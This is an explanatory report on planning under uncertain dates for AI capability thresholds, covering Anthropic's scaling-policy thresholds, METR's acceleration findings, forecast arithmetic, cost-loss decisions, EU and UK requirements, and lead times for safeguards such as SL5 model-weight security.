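# Decision-making when AI capability thresholds cannot be precisely dated

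## Capability thresholds and why they cannot be precisely dated

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which risks or effects change enough to call for a different response. For example, a developer might resolve to guard its models more closely once they can help an amateur make a biological weapon. A crossing is the moment an AI system first reaches such a level, whether or not anyone notices. Nobody can say in advance when a crossing will happen, and informed forecasters disagree by decades. Governments and developers still have to decide on budgets, buildings, laws and commitments now, and many of these take years to have any effect. In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise policymakers to prepare for a range of possible futures instead of asking when advanced AI will arrive.

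### Two thresholds in current use

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks by pairing capability thresholds with protective measures. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December, still lists it as the current version.

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns chemical and biological weapons. AI systems reach it when they can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" and to use them. Anthropic sets a separate threshold for novel weapons. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model to design and deploy one, when with only the best AI models of 2023 the team would have to recruit one of perhaps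 a few hundred world-leading specialists.

The other threshold concerns automated research, and Anthropic will treat it as met on either of two findings. The simpler finding is that its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of 5. The alternative is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, and this has several parts:

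- Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research.
- The rate must also be double the fastest that the company has seen without such contributions over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
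- If the trend continues, still greater acceleration must seem likely.

Under this definition, gains multiply rather than add. Anthropic gives the example of a baseline year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold gain. A company that doubles its researchers' productivity does not necessarily double its rate of progress, because progress may not rise in proportion to research input.

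An evaluator can test whether a particular model helps an amateur make a weapon. The acceleration test applies instead to a trend, which has no release date, so it is hard to identify the day the threshold is crossed.

### Vague wording, uncertain pace, late notice

Thresholds like these cannot be dated precisely because their wording is vague, the pace of progress is uncertain, and people may notice a crossing late. Better forecasting reduces only the uncertainty about pace.

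In *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 Forethought essay, the philosopher Toby Ord compares reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, to hiking into a cloud. The hikers first see the cloud from a distance, around a mountain. Hours later they notice a faint haze, which thickens until they can see ten metres ahead, then nine, then eight, and eventually thins again. No single step took them into the cloud, yet at some point they were plainly inside it, and they were right to bring ropes for the poor visibility. Ord concludes that a concept without a sharp edge can be useful for planning from a distance but becomes much less useful in the haze itself. He considers it already debatable whether AGI has arrived.

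In announcing an earlier version of its policy in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that pre-set capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. The weapons threshold depends heavily on the word "significantly", and no test score settles how much help is significant.

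Anthropic has tried to define its threshold for automated research more precisely. The February text spoke of compressing two years of AI progress into one, and readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. In April Anthropic chose the rate of progress. In July it decided that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but other factors slow it down, so that the overall rate stays flat. It added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Both clarifications are reasonable, but they also change the date on which the threshold would count as crossed. If AI tools doubled researchers' output while the growth of computing power stalled, the threshold would be crossed this year under the productivity reading of the February text, but might not be crossed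 at all under the rate-of-progress reading. More precise wording can therefore reduce ambiguity, at some risk of measuring something other than the original worry.

Even a perfectly worded threshold would be hard to date because the pace of progress is uncertain. The most detailed public evidence on that pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and that examined internal data at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the findings as showing that capabilities are advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times. A threshold four years away at the old pace would be about three years away at 1.3 times that pace, two years away at twice the pace, and sixteen months away at three times the pace. These figures assume that the new pace holds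 steady and that the distance to the threshold is known, and neither is safe to assume. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the same findings and notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

The range describes the present, not the future. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the confidential evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers on both sides remained significantly uncertain. The speed also surprised some close observers outside the company. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz adds that people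 with inside information had already been warning that little time was left.

Developers can be late to notice that a capability threshold has been crossed because capabilities are hard to measure in time. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out whether its models really help with biological weapons, and found that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report from METR's tests of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Some delay is unavoidable in detecting a trend. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that by the time test scores reveal faster progress, the research behind those scores has already taken place. Zinner also traces how Anthropic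 described this danger in its prospectus for investors. The company warned in October 2026 that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after the fact, and added a week later that this had already happened to it.

Even in hindsight, the candidate dates for crossing the automated-research threshold are far apart. In its August risk report, Anthropic judged that it had not reached the threshold, though SiliconANGLE noted that the company was "less confident in this assessment" than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated that the figures in the private version of the risk report imply an acceleration of 1.97 times, against a threshold of 2, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean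 towards no crossing by July. On 6 November Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, concluded that the crossing had happened. On 9 November Anthropic published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day it told investors it had determined that the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

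The last two statements are compatible, as Zinner notes, because the policy allows Anthropic to count an expected acceleration as well as an observed one. That wording sensibly guards against noticing a threshold too late, but it also lets the company declare one met before any existing model has reached it. A dispute over four months is small compared with forecasts that span decades, but it matters a good deal for a safeguard that has to be working on the day the threshold is crossed.

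### Two forecasts as a running example

A forecast of when a capability threshold will be crossed should give a probability distribution over dates. The most useful way to express it is as a cumulative probability, F(t) = P(T ≤ t), which is the chance that the crossing date T is no later than t. F(t) can only stay level or rise as t moves later. The 10th percentile is the date by which this chance reaches 10%. The median is the 50th percentile, so the forecaster thinks the crossing is as likely to come before it as after it. An 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, leaving a 10% chance on either side.

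Two forecasts from Forethought's essay will serve as examples. One is Ord's, and he attributes the other to Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and is a leading figure among those who expect advanced AI soon.

| | Kokotajlo | Ord |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI that could take over the world if its aims went wrong, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress |
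| 10th percentile | 2027 | about 2029 (3 years away) |
| Median | 2030 | 2038 |
| 90th percentile | after 2050 | about 2126 (100 years away) |

The two forecasts use different thresholds. An AI system might match top experts for some time before the world's rate of progress doubled, so part of the eight-year gap between the medians may reflect different definitions rather than disagreement. Treating the two as rival forecasts of a single threshold is a simplification for illustration. Both forecasts date from 2026, and the forecasters may revise them.

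No single year summarizes either forecast well. Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028, yet he gives only a 27% chance of a crossing by then, because much of the probability falls in later decades. His median of four years is not much better as a summary. Ord remarks that almost everyone would take "4 years" to mean three to five years, when Kokotajlo means a 10% chance within one year and a 10% chance beyond twenty-five. The two forecasts also overlap far more than their medians suggest. Ord, whose median is later, still gives about a 1 in 5 chance of a crossing in the next five years, while Kokotajlo gives at least a 10% chance of one after 2050.

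Forecasters have revised their dates in both directions. Since 2023, Kokotajlo's dates have moved later, while those of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI who expects the full automation of remote work around 2045, have moved earlier. Overall, forecasts have moved earlier. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years, and Sarma and colleagues find the same trend in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. They also show how much the answer depends on the question. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Definitions explain only part of the spread, since people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

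Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has one of the earlier forecasts. According to Forethought's essay, in early 2025 he expected AI comparable to a country of highly intelligent people possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. Kokotajlo gives only about an even chance of reaching a similar, but not identical, threshold by 2030. Forecasts have recently moved earlier again. According to Mowshowitz, METR's findings about Anthropic led many people to shorten theirs in November 2026.

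### The decisions at stake

The most immediate decision is when to start on protective measures. Each has a lead time, the time from deciding on it to having it work. Suppose a government orders a secure computing facility at the end of 2026 and it takes four years to open. The chance that the threshold is crossed before then is about 50% on Kokotajlo's forecast and between 10% and 20% on Ord's.

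Uncertain dates also complicate a government's choice of measures. A plan for a threshold crossed in 2028 can assume roughly the present companies, chips and political leaders. Ord points out that all of these may have changed by 2035, so a measure designed closely around today's industry could be useless in half of the futures it is meant to cover.

A trigger is an observation, agreed in advance, that sets off a stated action. If the trigger is set exactly at the threshold, where the uncertainty Ord describes is greatest, evaluators may recognise it only after the threshold has been crossed. A trigger set well below the threshold gives earlier warning, but it means acting sooner than necessary and perhaps for nothing.

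Developers and governments can promise to take a measure by a fixed date, or they can make an if-then commitment, which is a promise to take the measure if a stated capability appears. An if-then commitment requires no forecast of the date, but someone must be able to recognise when the threshold has been crossed. For automated research at Anthropic, outside evaluators with months of work and access to confidential data could say only that a July crossing was plausible.

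## Calculating the chance of a crossing within a planning window

A planning window is the period a decision covers, such as a budget cycle, a term of office or the working life of a facility. A government deciding whether to pay for a protective measure needs to know how likely a crossing is within that period. It can calculate this from any forecast that gives cumulative probabilities, even one that spans decades. It can then use the result to weigh the measure's cost against the harm it would prevent.

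### From a forecast to a probability

The planner first fixes the threshold, then the date t on which the window opens and its length W. The next step is to read the cumulative probability at both ends of the window, F(t) and F(t + W). The difference is the chance that the crossing falls inside the window. If the window opens and no crossing has happened, all the earlier dates drop out. Dividing by the probability that remains makes the rest add up to 100% again:

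P = (F(t + W) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

In Forethought's essay, Ord splits Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term. The forecast gives a 28% chance of a crossing in the current term, which ends in January 2029, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. An official who takes office in January 2029, with no crossing so far, should put the chance for the new term at 35 / (100 − 28), or 49%. If the next four years also pass without a crossing, the chance for the following term is 13 / (100 − 63), or 35%.

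Dividing by the probability that no crossing has happened yet makes little difference for a window that opens now. Kokotajlo's 10th percentile is 2027, so the probability of a crossing by the end of 2026 is at most 10%, and it reaches 50% in 2030. The chance of a crossing during a four-year budget that runs to the end of 2030 is therefore between 44% and 50%. Ord's forecast puts the chance of a crossing within five years at 1 in 5, and interpolating from it gives roughly 15% for the same budget.

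The formula assumes that the planner knows no crossing has happened yet, which was in doubt for automated research at Anthropic for much of 2026. A planner who is unsure can estimate the probability q that the crossing has already happened and use q + (1 − q)P as the chance of being past the threshold by the end of the window. If q is 10% and P is 25%, that chance is 32.5%. The formula also accounts only for the absence of a crossing so far, so other evidence about the pace of progress requires a new forecast.

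### How the chance changes from year to year

The hazard rate is the chance of a crossing in the next short period, given that it has not happened yet. Applying the window formula to a very short window gives h(t) = f(t) / (1 − F(t)), where f(t) is the slope of F at date t. If the yearly chance is always h, the chance over W years is 1 − (1 − h)^W. A 10% yearly chance gives 34% over four years, less than the 40% found by adding the four yearly chances.

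The running forecasts imply these average rates:

| Forecast | Period | Chance of a crossing in the period, if none before | Average chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2026 to January 2029 | 28% | 10–11% |
| Kokotajlo | January 2029 to January 2033 | 49% | 15% |
| Kokotajlo | January 2033 to January 2037 | 35% | 10% |
| Ord | 2026 to 2029 | 10% | 3% |
| Ord | 2029 to 2031 | 11% | 6% |
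| Ord | 2031 to 2038 | 38% | 6% |
| Ord | 2038 to 2126 | 80% | 2% |

In both forecasts, the yearly chance of a crossing rises for a while and then falls because a long wait is evidence that the remaining obstacles are hard. Passing the median date without a crossing therefore doesn't mean that one is imminent. If Kokotajlo's forecast is right and no crossing has happened by January 2033, the yearly chance drops by about a third.

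Yearly rates are useful for measures with running costs, such as a monitoring team that a government can fund one year at a time, but for a building, planners need the probability of a crossing over its whole working life.

### Combining rival forecasts

A planner with no good reason to prefer one forecaster can average several forecasts. Ord argues that informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of dates. A forecaster with that confidence would have to think that equally informed peers are very unlikely to see things more clearly, when they do about half the time. He suggests a mixture of three 2023 forecasts, by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, as a reasonable choice.

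A mixture is a weighted average of the forecasters' probabilities that the crossing will have happened by date t, F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t), with weights that add up to one. Averaging the forecast dates instead can produce a date that every forecaster considers impossible. If one forecaster is certain of a crossing in 2028 and another is certain of 2040, the average is 2034, and a planner who relied on it would see no risk before 2030. A mixture with equal weights gives a 50% chance of a crossing before 2030.

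With equal weights, the running forecasts give (50 + 15) / 2, or about 33%, by the end of 2030. Some forecasters prefer to average the odds by multiplying them together and taking the square root, which gives about 30%. The choice of method hardly matters here, but it matters much more when one forecaster is close to certain. For probabilities of 50% and 0.1%, the simple average is 25% and the odds method gives 3%. The simple average is safer if the planner suspects that the confident forecaster has overlooked something.

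The weights should also change as time passes. Kokotajlo gives a 72% chance that no crossing happens before January 2029, and Ord gives about 90%. If none has happened by then, weights that started equal should become 44% for Kokotajlo and 56% for Ord. Averaging the two forecasts before applying the window formula makes this adjustment automatically.

Averaging the forecasts does not fix all their weaknesses. Forecasters who study the same trends may make the same mistakes, and the two forecasts used here concern somewhat different thresholds, so their average does not describe any exact event.

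### How high a probability justifies acting

Suppose a measure costs C, an unprotected crossing would cause an expected loss L, and the measure would prevent a share e of that loss. Without the measure, the expected loss is pL, where p is the chance of a crossing while the measure would be working. With it, the expected total is C + p(1 − e)L. The measure is worth its cost if

C + p(1 − e)L < pL, which simplifies to p > C / (eL).

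The right-hand side is the break-even probability. L should be the average loss across everything that might follow a crossing. If a crossing has a 5% chance of leading to a $40 billion disaster and otherwise does no harm, L is $2 billion.

This cost-loss rule comes from weather forecasting. The Swedish meteorologist Anders Ångström described it in 1922, and the American meteorologists J. C. Thompson and Glenn Brier developed it in the 1950s. In its simplest form, which assumes that protection prevents the whole loss, the rule is to protect when p > C/L. A fruit grower who can spend $1,000 on heaters to save a $10,000 crop should light them whenever the chance of a killing frost exceeds 10%. The grower faces the same choice on many nights and can check whether frost follows about one in ten of the 10% forecasts. A capability threshold is first crossed only once, so nobody can check a forecaster's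 probabilities for it in this way.

The rule shows when a disagreement about dates matters. Take a four-year monitoring programme that can start at once and would prevent half of a $2 billion loss, so that eL is $1 billion. The table compares three possible costs:

| Cost of the programme | Break-even probability | On Kokotajlo's forecast (about 50%) | On Ord's forecast (about 15%) |
|---|---|---|---|
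| $100 million | 10% | Act | Act |
| $300 million | 30% | Act | Do not act |
| $600 million | 60% | Do not act | Do not act |

The two forecasts have medians eight years apart, but they lead to different decisions only if the programme costs between about $150 million and $500 million. At $300 million, mixing the forecasts gives a 33% chance of a crossing within the window, which narrowly favours acting, while averaging their odds gives a tie. A planner should not rely on either result and would do better to look for a cheaper version of the programme.

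Uncertainty about the loss can matter more than uncertainty about the date. If the $300 million programme would prevent $10 billion of losses instead of $1 billion, the break-even probability falls from 30% to 3%, and acting is worthwhile under both forecasts. Officials who seem to be arguing about timelines may actually disagree about how bad an unprotected crossing would be.

The rule gives every dollar of loss the same weight, however large the total, whereas many governments would pay extra to avoid a catastrophe. It also compares acting now only with never acting, which leaves out the option of deciding later.

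### What the EU and the UK ask for

The EU already asks leading developers for forecasts of this kind. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the code as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Developers define risk tiers for dangers such as cyberattacks. For each danger, Measure 1.1 (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) requires a developer to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached.

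The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May, shows what such an estimate would involve. In its second tier for biological and chemical risks, a model can help people with a basic technical background create known threats. In the third, a model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. A developer whose best model is in the second tier would have to estimate when it will have one in the third, and the framework's tables of tiers give no dates.

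The code allows either a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. A range alone is of limited use because "2027 to 2029" could be a 50% interval or a 95% one. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) has a better format, with blanks for the probability of exceeding the current tier within a stated number of months and for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. With those figures, a regulator could apply the window formula directly.

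Each developer forecasts only its own models, while a government usually wants to know when the first developer will cross a threshold. Suppose three developers each report a 20% chance of crossing in the coming year. If their progress is independent, the chance that at least one crosses is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If they would all cross together or not at all, it is 20%. The government cannot tell from the three reports which figure is closer to the truth. Under the code, developers may use aggregate forecasts and joint estimates, which could help if the participants also forecast when the first developer will cross.

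The code's signatories meet in a taskforce chaired by the EU's AI Office, and at a meeting in March 2026 they discussed forecasts pooled across the industry. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the next meeting, on 17 July, covered other topics, including monitoring models after release and what a developer may do when competitors deploy unsafe systems. The AI Office can now press developers harder for information. It gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests three weeks later, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

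The UK's national risk assessment uses a much shorter window. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) report in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that it excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or that officials consider less likely than a 1-in-100,000-year event. They cite works from 2018 and 2021, and the government may have changed the rules since. A two-year window from the end of 2026 covers at most 27% of the probability in Kokotajlo's forecast and less than 10% in Ord's. Both figures are far above the likelihood cutoff, so the time limit rather than the likelihood cutoff excludes most of the risk.

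The UK can also prepare through its National Capabilities Assessment, which tests how well the government could respond to emergencies in general and in 2026 covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues would extend this approach to AI by rating what a government can do against a wide range of scenarios, without first estimating how likely each scenario is. They tried it on 13 of 65 capabilities and found that most ways of setting priorities produced nearly the same ranking, which is encouraging but preliminary. They acknowledge that the method identifies what a government should have but not when it should invest. Deciding when to invest still requires at least a rough estimate of the probability.

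### Common errors

A two-year horizon works especially badly for measures that take longer than two years to build. If a secure facility takes four years, a government that waits until the crossing appears to be two years away will open it two years late. Repeating the calculation every two years does not solve this. On Ord's forecast, the chance of a crossing in any two-year window before 2038 is never much above 12%, so a government with a break-even probability of 15% could decline to build every time, even though the chance of a crossing by 2038 is 50%. It would be wrongly comparing the full cost of a long-lived building with only two years of risk.

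The window for such a measure should run from the day it starts working to the end of its useful life. If ℓ is the lead time and W now runs from the decision to the end of the measure's life, the probability is (F(t + W) − F(t + ℓ)) / (1 − F(t)). If W is shorter than ℓ, the measure never works within that period and the probability is zero. Suppose the government orders the facility at the end of 2026, opens it four years later and uses it until 2050. Under Kokotajlo's forecast, less than 45% of the remaining probability falls in those years, because about half falls before the opening and more than a tenth after 2050. Under Ord's, at least about 45% does. Ord's later forecast therefore gives a slightly stronger case for building, provided the facility is useful only if it opens before the crossing. If it would also limit harm after an earlier crossing, the government should count part of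 that benefit too, and Kokotajlo's forecast may then give the stronger case.

Ord applies a similar calculation to his own work. He once thought it was too late to write another book, because a book needs about five years to have a real effect. He now finds that argument weaker, because his forecast gives the book about a 4 in 5 chance of being in time.

Planning on the median is another error. A safeguard that will be ready on the median date has a 50% chance of being late. Planning only for the most likely period is no better. The next presidential term is the most likely one on Kokotajlo's forecast, but there is a 65% chance that the crossing falls outside it. Ord warns that officials who are given a wide range of dates may pick the one they like best. He compares them to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it will not.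 Under the cost-loss rule, the mayor should pay for any precaution that costs less than a fifth of the losses it would prevent in an eruption.

Very small probabilities need particular care because forecasters have little evidence for them. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a crossing next year at 0.1%, and a precaution has a break-even probability of 1%. The precaution is not justified on that estimate alone. But if there is a 5% chance that the forecaster's model is wrong and the true figure is 20%, the overall chance is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 1.1%, which is enough to justify the precaution. When the break-even probability is this low, the planner should ask how likely it is that the forecaster has missed something, which can't be learned from a more exact calculation with the same model.

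## How long security and technical safeguards take to build

The example facility's lead time has so far been an assumption, but a real planner has to estimate it, and an error can matter as much as a wrong forecast. On Kokotajlo's forecast, a safeguard that works by January 2029 has a 28% chance of coming after the crossing. If it is delayed to January 2033, the chance is 63%. On Ord's forecast, the same delay raises the chance from about 10% to nearly 30%. Lead times are easier to estimate than crossing dates, because people have built secure facilities, designed chips and vetted staff many times.

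### Estimating a lead time

The planner splits the measure into parts and notes which of them must wait for others. If part i takes dᵢ years, it finishes at

Eᵢ = dᵢ + (the latest finishing time among the parts it waits for),

or simply at dᵢ if it waits for nothing. The slowest chain of dependent parts is the critical path, and its length is the lead time. Testing belongs at the end of the chain, since nobody can test a complete system before its last part arrives.

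One example is a secure data centre ordered at the end of 2026. The building shell takes 18 to 24 months in most US markets, according to *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026). The property firm JLL puts the average US wait for power at four years. The other durations below are assumptions for illustration.

| Part | Waits for | Duration | Finishes after |
|---|---|---|---|
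| Design | nothing | 6 months | 0.5 years |
| Building | design | 2 years | 2.5 years |
| Power | nothing | 4 years | 4 years |
| Chips with new security features | nothing | 3 years | 3 years |
| Recruiting and vetting staff | nothing | 1 year | 1 year |
| Installation and testing | everything else | 6 months | 4.5 years |

The centre opens in mid-2031. Halving the construction time would not bring that date forward, because the finished building would just spend longer without electricity. On a site that already has power, the chips become the slowest part and the centre opens in mid-2030. If suitable chips are also on sale, it opens at the end of 2029.

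Using a single time estimate for each part makes the plan look safer than it is. If power, chips and staff each have an 80% chance of being ready on time, and their delays are unrelated, the chance that all three are ready on time is 0.8³, or about 51%. The chance is somewhat higher if the delays share a cause, because the parts then tend to be late together.

Planners also tend to assume the work will go well. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979, and their remedy was to look at how comparable projects turned out. The planner divides each project's actual time by its planned time and multiplies the new estimate by the resulting ratios. Suppose half of the projects took no more than 1.2 times as long as planned, and nine in ten no more than 1.6 times. A planned 3.5 years then becomes 4.2 years for an even chance of being ready, and 5.6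 years for a 90% chance.

Durations measured on finished projects already include the usual delays, so they need no such correction, but they can still vary a lot. Epoch AI tracks large AI data centres using satellite images and permits. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that Epoch's times from construction to operation range from just over a year to about 3.6 years. Some of those sites were still unfinished, so part of the range is projected.

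Planners can also underestimate lead times by using a figure that covers only part of the process. In early 2026 the US government's vetting council, the Performance Accountability Council, announced the fastest background investigations in over a decade. Its *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gave an average of 57 days for a Top Secret investigation, excluding the slowest tenth of cases. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, later reported that the whole process took an average of 243 days across all industry applicants, more than four times as long. That included 20 days to begin the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide.

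### The case of Security Level 5

The best-documented lead time for an AI safeguard concerns the protection of model weights, the learned numbers that hold a model's abilities. A thief who copies them can run the model without its developer's restrictions. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) set out five security levels, each named for the attackers it should stop:

| Level | Attackers a system at this level can probably stop |
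|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and malicious insiders |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND's security requirements rise steeply at the higher levels, from two independent layers of security at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024 its researchers judged that SL5 was not yet possible. Thiergart (2025) guessed in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them broadly at SL3 in 2026. Both are outside estimates rather than audits.

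After interviewing 32 experts, RAND's researchers concluded that developers could carry out most of the urgent measures, such as keeping fewer copies of the model weights and letting fewer people access them, in about a year if they prioritized the work. The measures needed against the most capable states might take five years, but RAND gives that figure only as an example of "significant time", so it is closer to an informed guess than to a schedule.

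The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from the main developers, has since tried to work out what work those years involve. In March it published its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The standard is designed for an attack equal to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The 4 June version has 43 specific requirements, called controls, in 10 families. They are adapted from a general catalogue by NIST, the US standards agency, and cover only long-lead items, the parts of a measure that must start years ahead. A developer would need many more controls to reach SL5, but could leave most of those until later.

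Buildings come first because their security is part of the structure. The SL5 draft calls for rooms with unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, no windows where safety codes allow, and shielding to stop radio signals leaking out. According to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, including such features from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding them later, and is sometimes the only way. But builders have to commit before official guidance is ready. NIST's first public draft on the subject, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), came out only in July. A NIST workshop that month still had separate talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework (NIST, 2026).

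With chips, the delay comes instead from the design cycle. The draft requires AI chips that can protect their own memory even if an attacker controls the computer around them. Designers must add this protection before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory, so a buyer who asks for it later has to wait for the next design. Nvidia's Blackwell chips don't meet this requirement because their memory protection depends on the computer's main processor. Thiergart and colleagues mention avoiding the wait by letting chips run only a small set of programs checked in advance. This needs no help from the manufacturer but may make the system harder to use.

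Staffing takes time because the organisation has to build a vetting system before it can vet anyone. The draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Only people at the top level may enter the secure rooms unescorted, and they must always go in pairs. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are enough against a determined state, and suggest that developers may need government help or new legal powers, which also take time to arrange.

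#### Does SL5 by 2028 or 2029 require starting now?

Thiergart and colleagues write that keeping the option of SL5 open for 2028 or 2029 "requires starting now". They seem to have based these dates on when developers may need the protection, rather than on an estimate of how long the work will take. The draft's main use case is a company close to automating its own AI research, and the draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028.

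The claim holds up well if it means that waiting would be too late. The data-centre example takes 4.5 years, so finishing by the end of 2029 would mean starting in mid-2025. A developer that starts at the end of 2026 can meet that date only if its site already has power and its chips already exist or are well advanced. RAND's five years also end in 2029 if they began when the estimate appeared, but the task force did not form until March 2025.

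The case that starting now is enough is much weaker. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* includes whether suitable chips will arrive in time. No one knows how to reliably detect malicious material in a model's training data either, and Thiergart and colleagues say that this needs a research breakthrough. Planners can't estimate how long a breakthrough will take from past projects, as they can for building a wall.

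Experts also disagree about how well the finished security system would work. Some of those RAND interviewed thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, in which case developers would not need more expensive ones. Others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states, which could then steal the weights even if developers met every deadline.

A less ambitious version may be ready sooner. In August, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposed SL5 sites that only run trained models and concluded that proven technology is enough to build them today. Detailed design, prototyping and construction would still take time. The sites would have limited connectivity, fixed software and tight restrictions on who can enter, which would suit an emergency service better than a laboratory that trains new models. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, had suggested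 small sites of this kind as a step towards full-scale ones costing tens of billions of dollars. The small sites could also hold a model in an emergency, if its developer discovers only after training that it needs protection.

#### Activation within three to six months

Activation time is the time needed to switch on a measure whose long-lead items are already in place. The task force wants developers to have the buildings, chips and staff ready, so that they can adopt SL5 rules quickly if they decide to. It doesn't ask them to work under those rules now, which would slow their research. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a target of three to six months from the decision to adopt the rules, and the draft standard gives six. No developer has reached SL5, so nobody has tested these targets.

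An average Top Secret clearance takes 243 days, or about eight months, which is longer than the whole activation period. A private system might be faster, but a developer would still be wise to vet staff before it decides to activate. Moving people who already have clearance takes up to two days within the US Department of War, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. Under the draft standard, staff at the top level are screened again every 13 months, so keeping the option to activate costs money even if the developer never uses it.

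The three to six months also begin only when someone decides to start. Anthropic may have crossed its automated-research threshold in July, but it announced that it had met the threshold four months later, so a six-month activation starting at the announcement would end ten months after the possible crossing. The Institute for Security and Technology had expected developers to reach such thresholds before SL5 was available, and if outside estimates placing Anthropic at SL3 are right, Anthropic has now reached one before SL5 was available.

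### Lead times for other safeguards

Most other technical safeguards require less construction than SL5, and their lead times are shorter but less well documented. The figures in the table are rough guesses based on what each measure involves, and a planner should replace them with estimates from the people who would do the work.

| Measure | Lead time | Activation time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
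| Urgent protections for model weights | About 1 year | Already running | Expert judgement (RAND) |
| SL5 for a whole developer | About 5 years from 2024 | 3–6 months | Expert judgement; activation time is an untested target |
| Large data centre, without extra security | 1 to 3.6 years | Weeks to months | Partly measured (GlobeSt); activation time is a rough guess |
| Staff with Top Secret clearance | 8 months | Up to 2 days | Measured (ClearanceJobs, Performance Accountability Council) |
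| Misuse classifiers | Several months to a year | Days | Rough guess |
| Monitoring of internal AI agents | About 1 year | Days | Guess by analogy with RAND's estimate for insider-threat programmes |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Weeks for simple tests; longer than the gap between models for laboratory trials | Days to weeks | Rough guess for simple tests; Anthropic's experience for trials |
| Chips for verifying agreements | 3 years or more | Months | Rough guess from the need to design features into chips |
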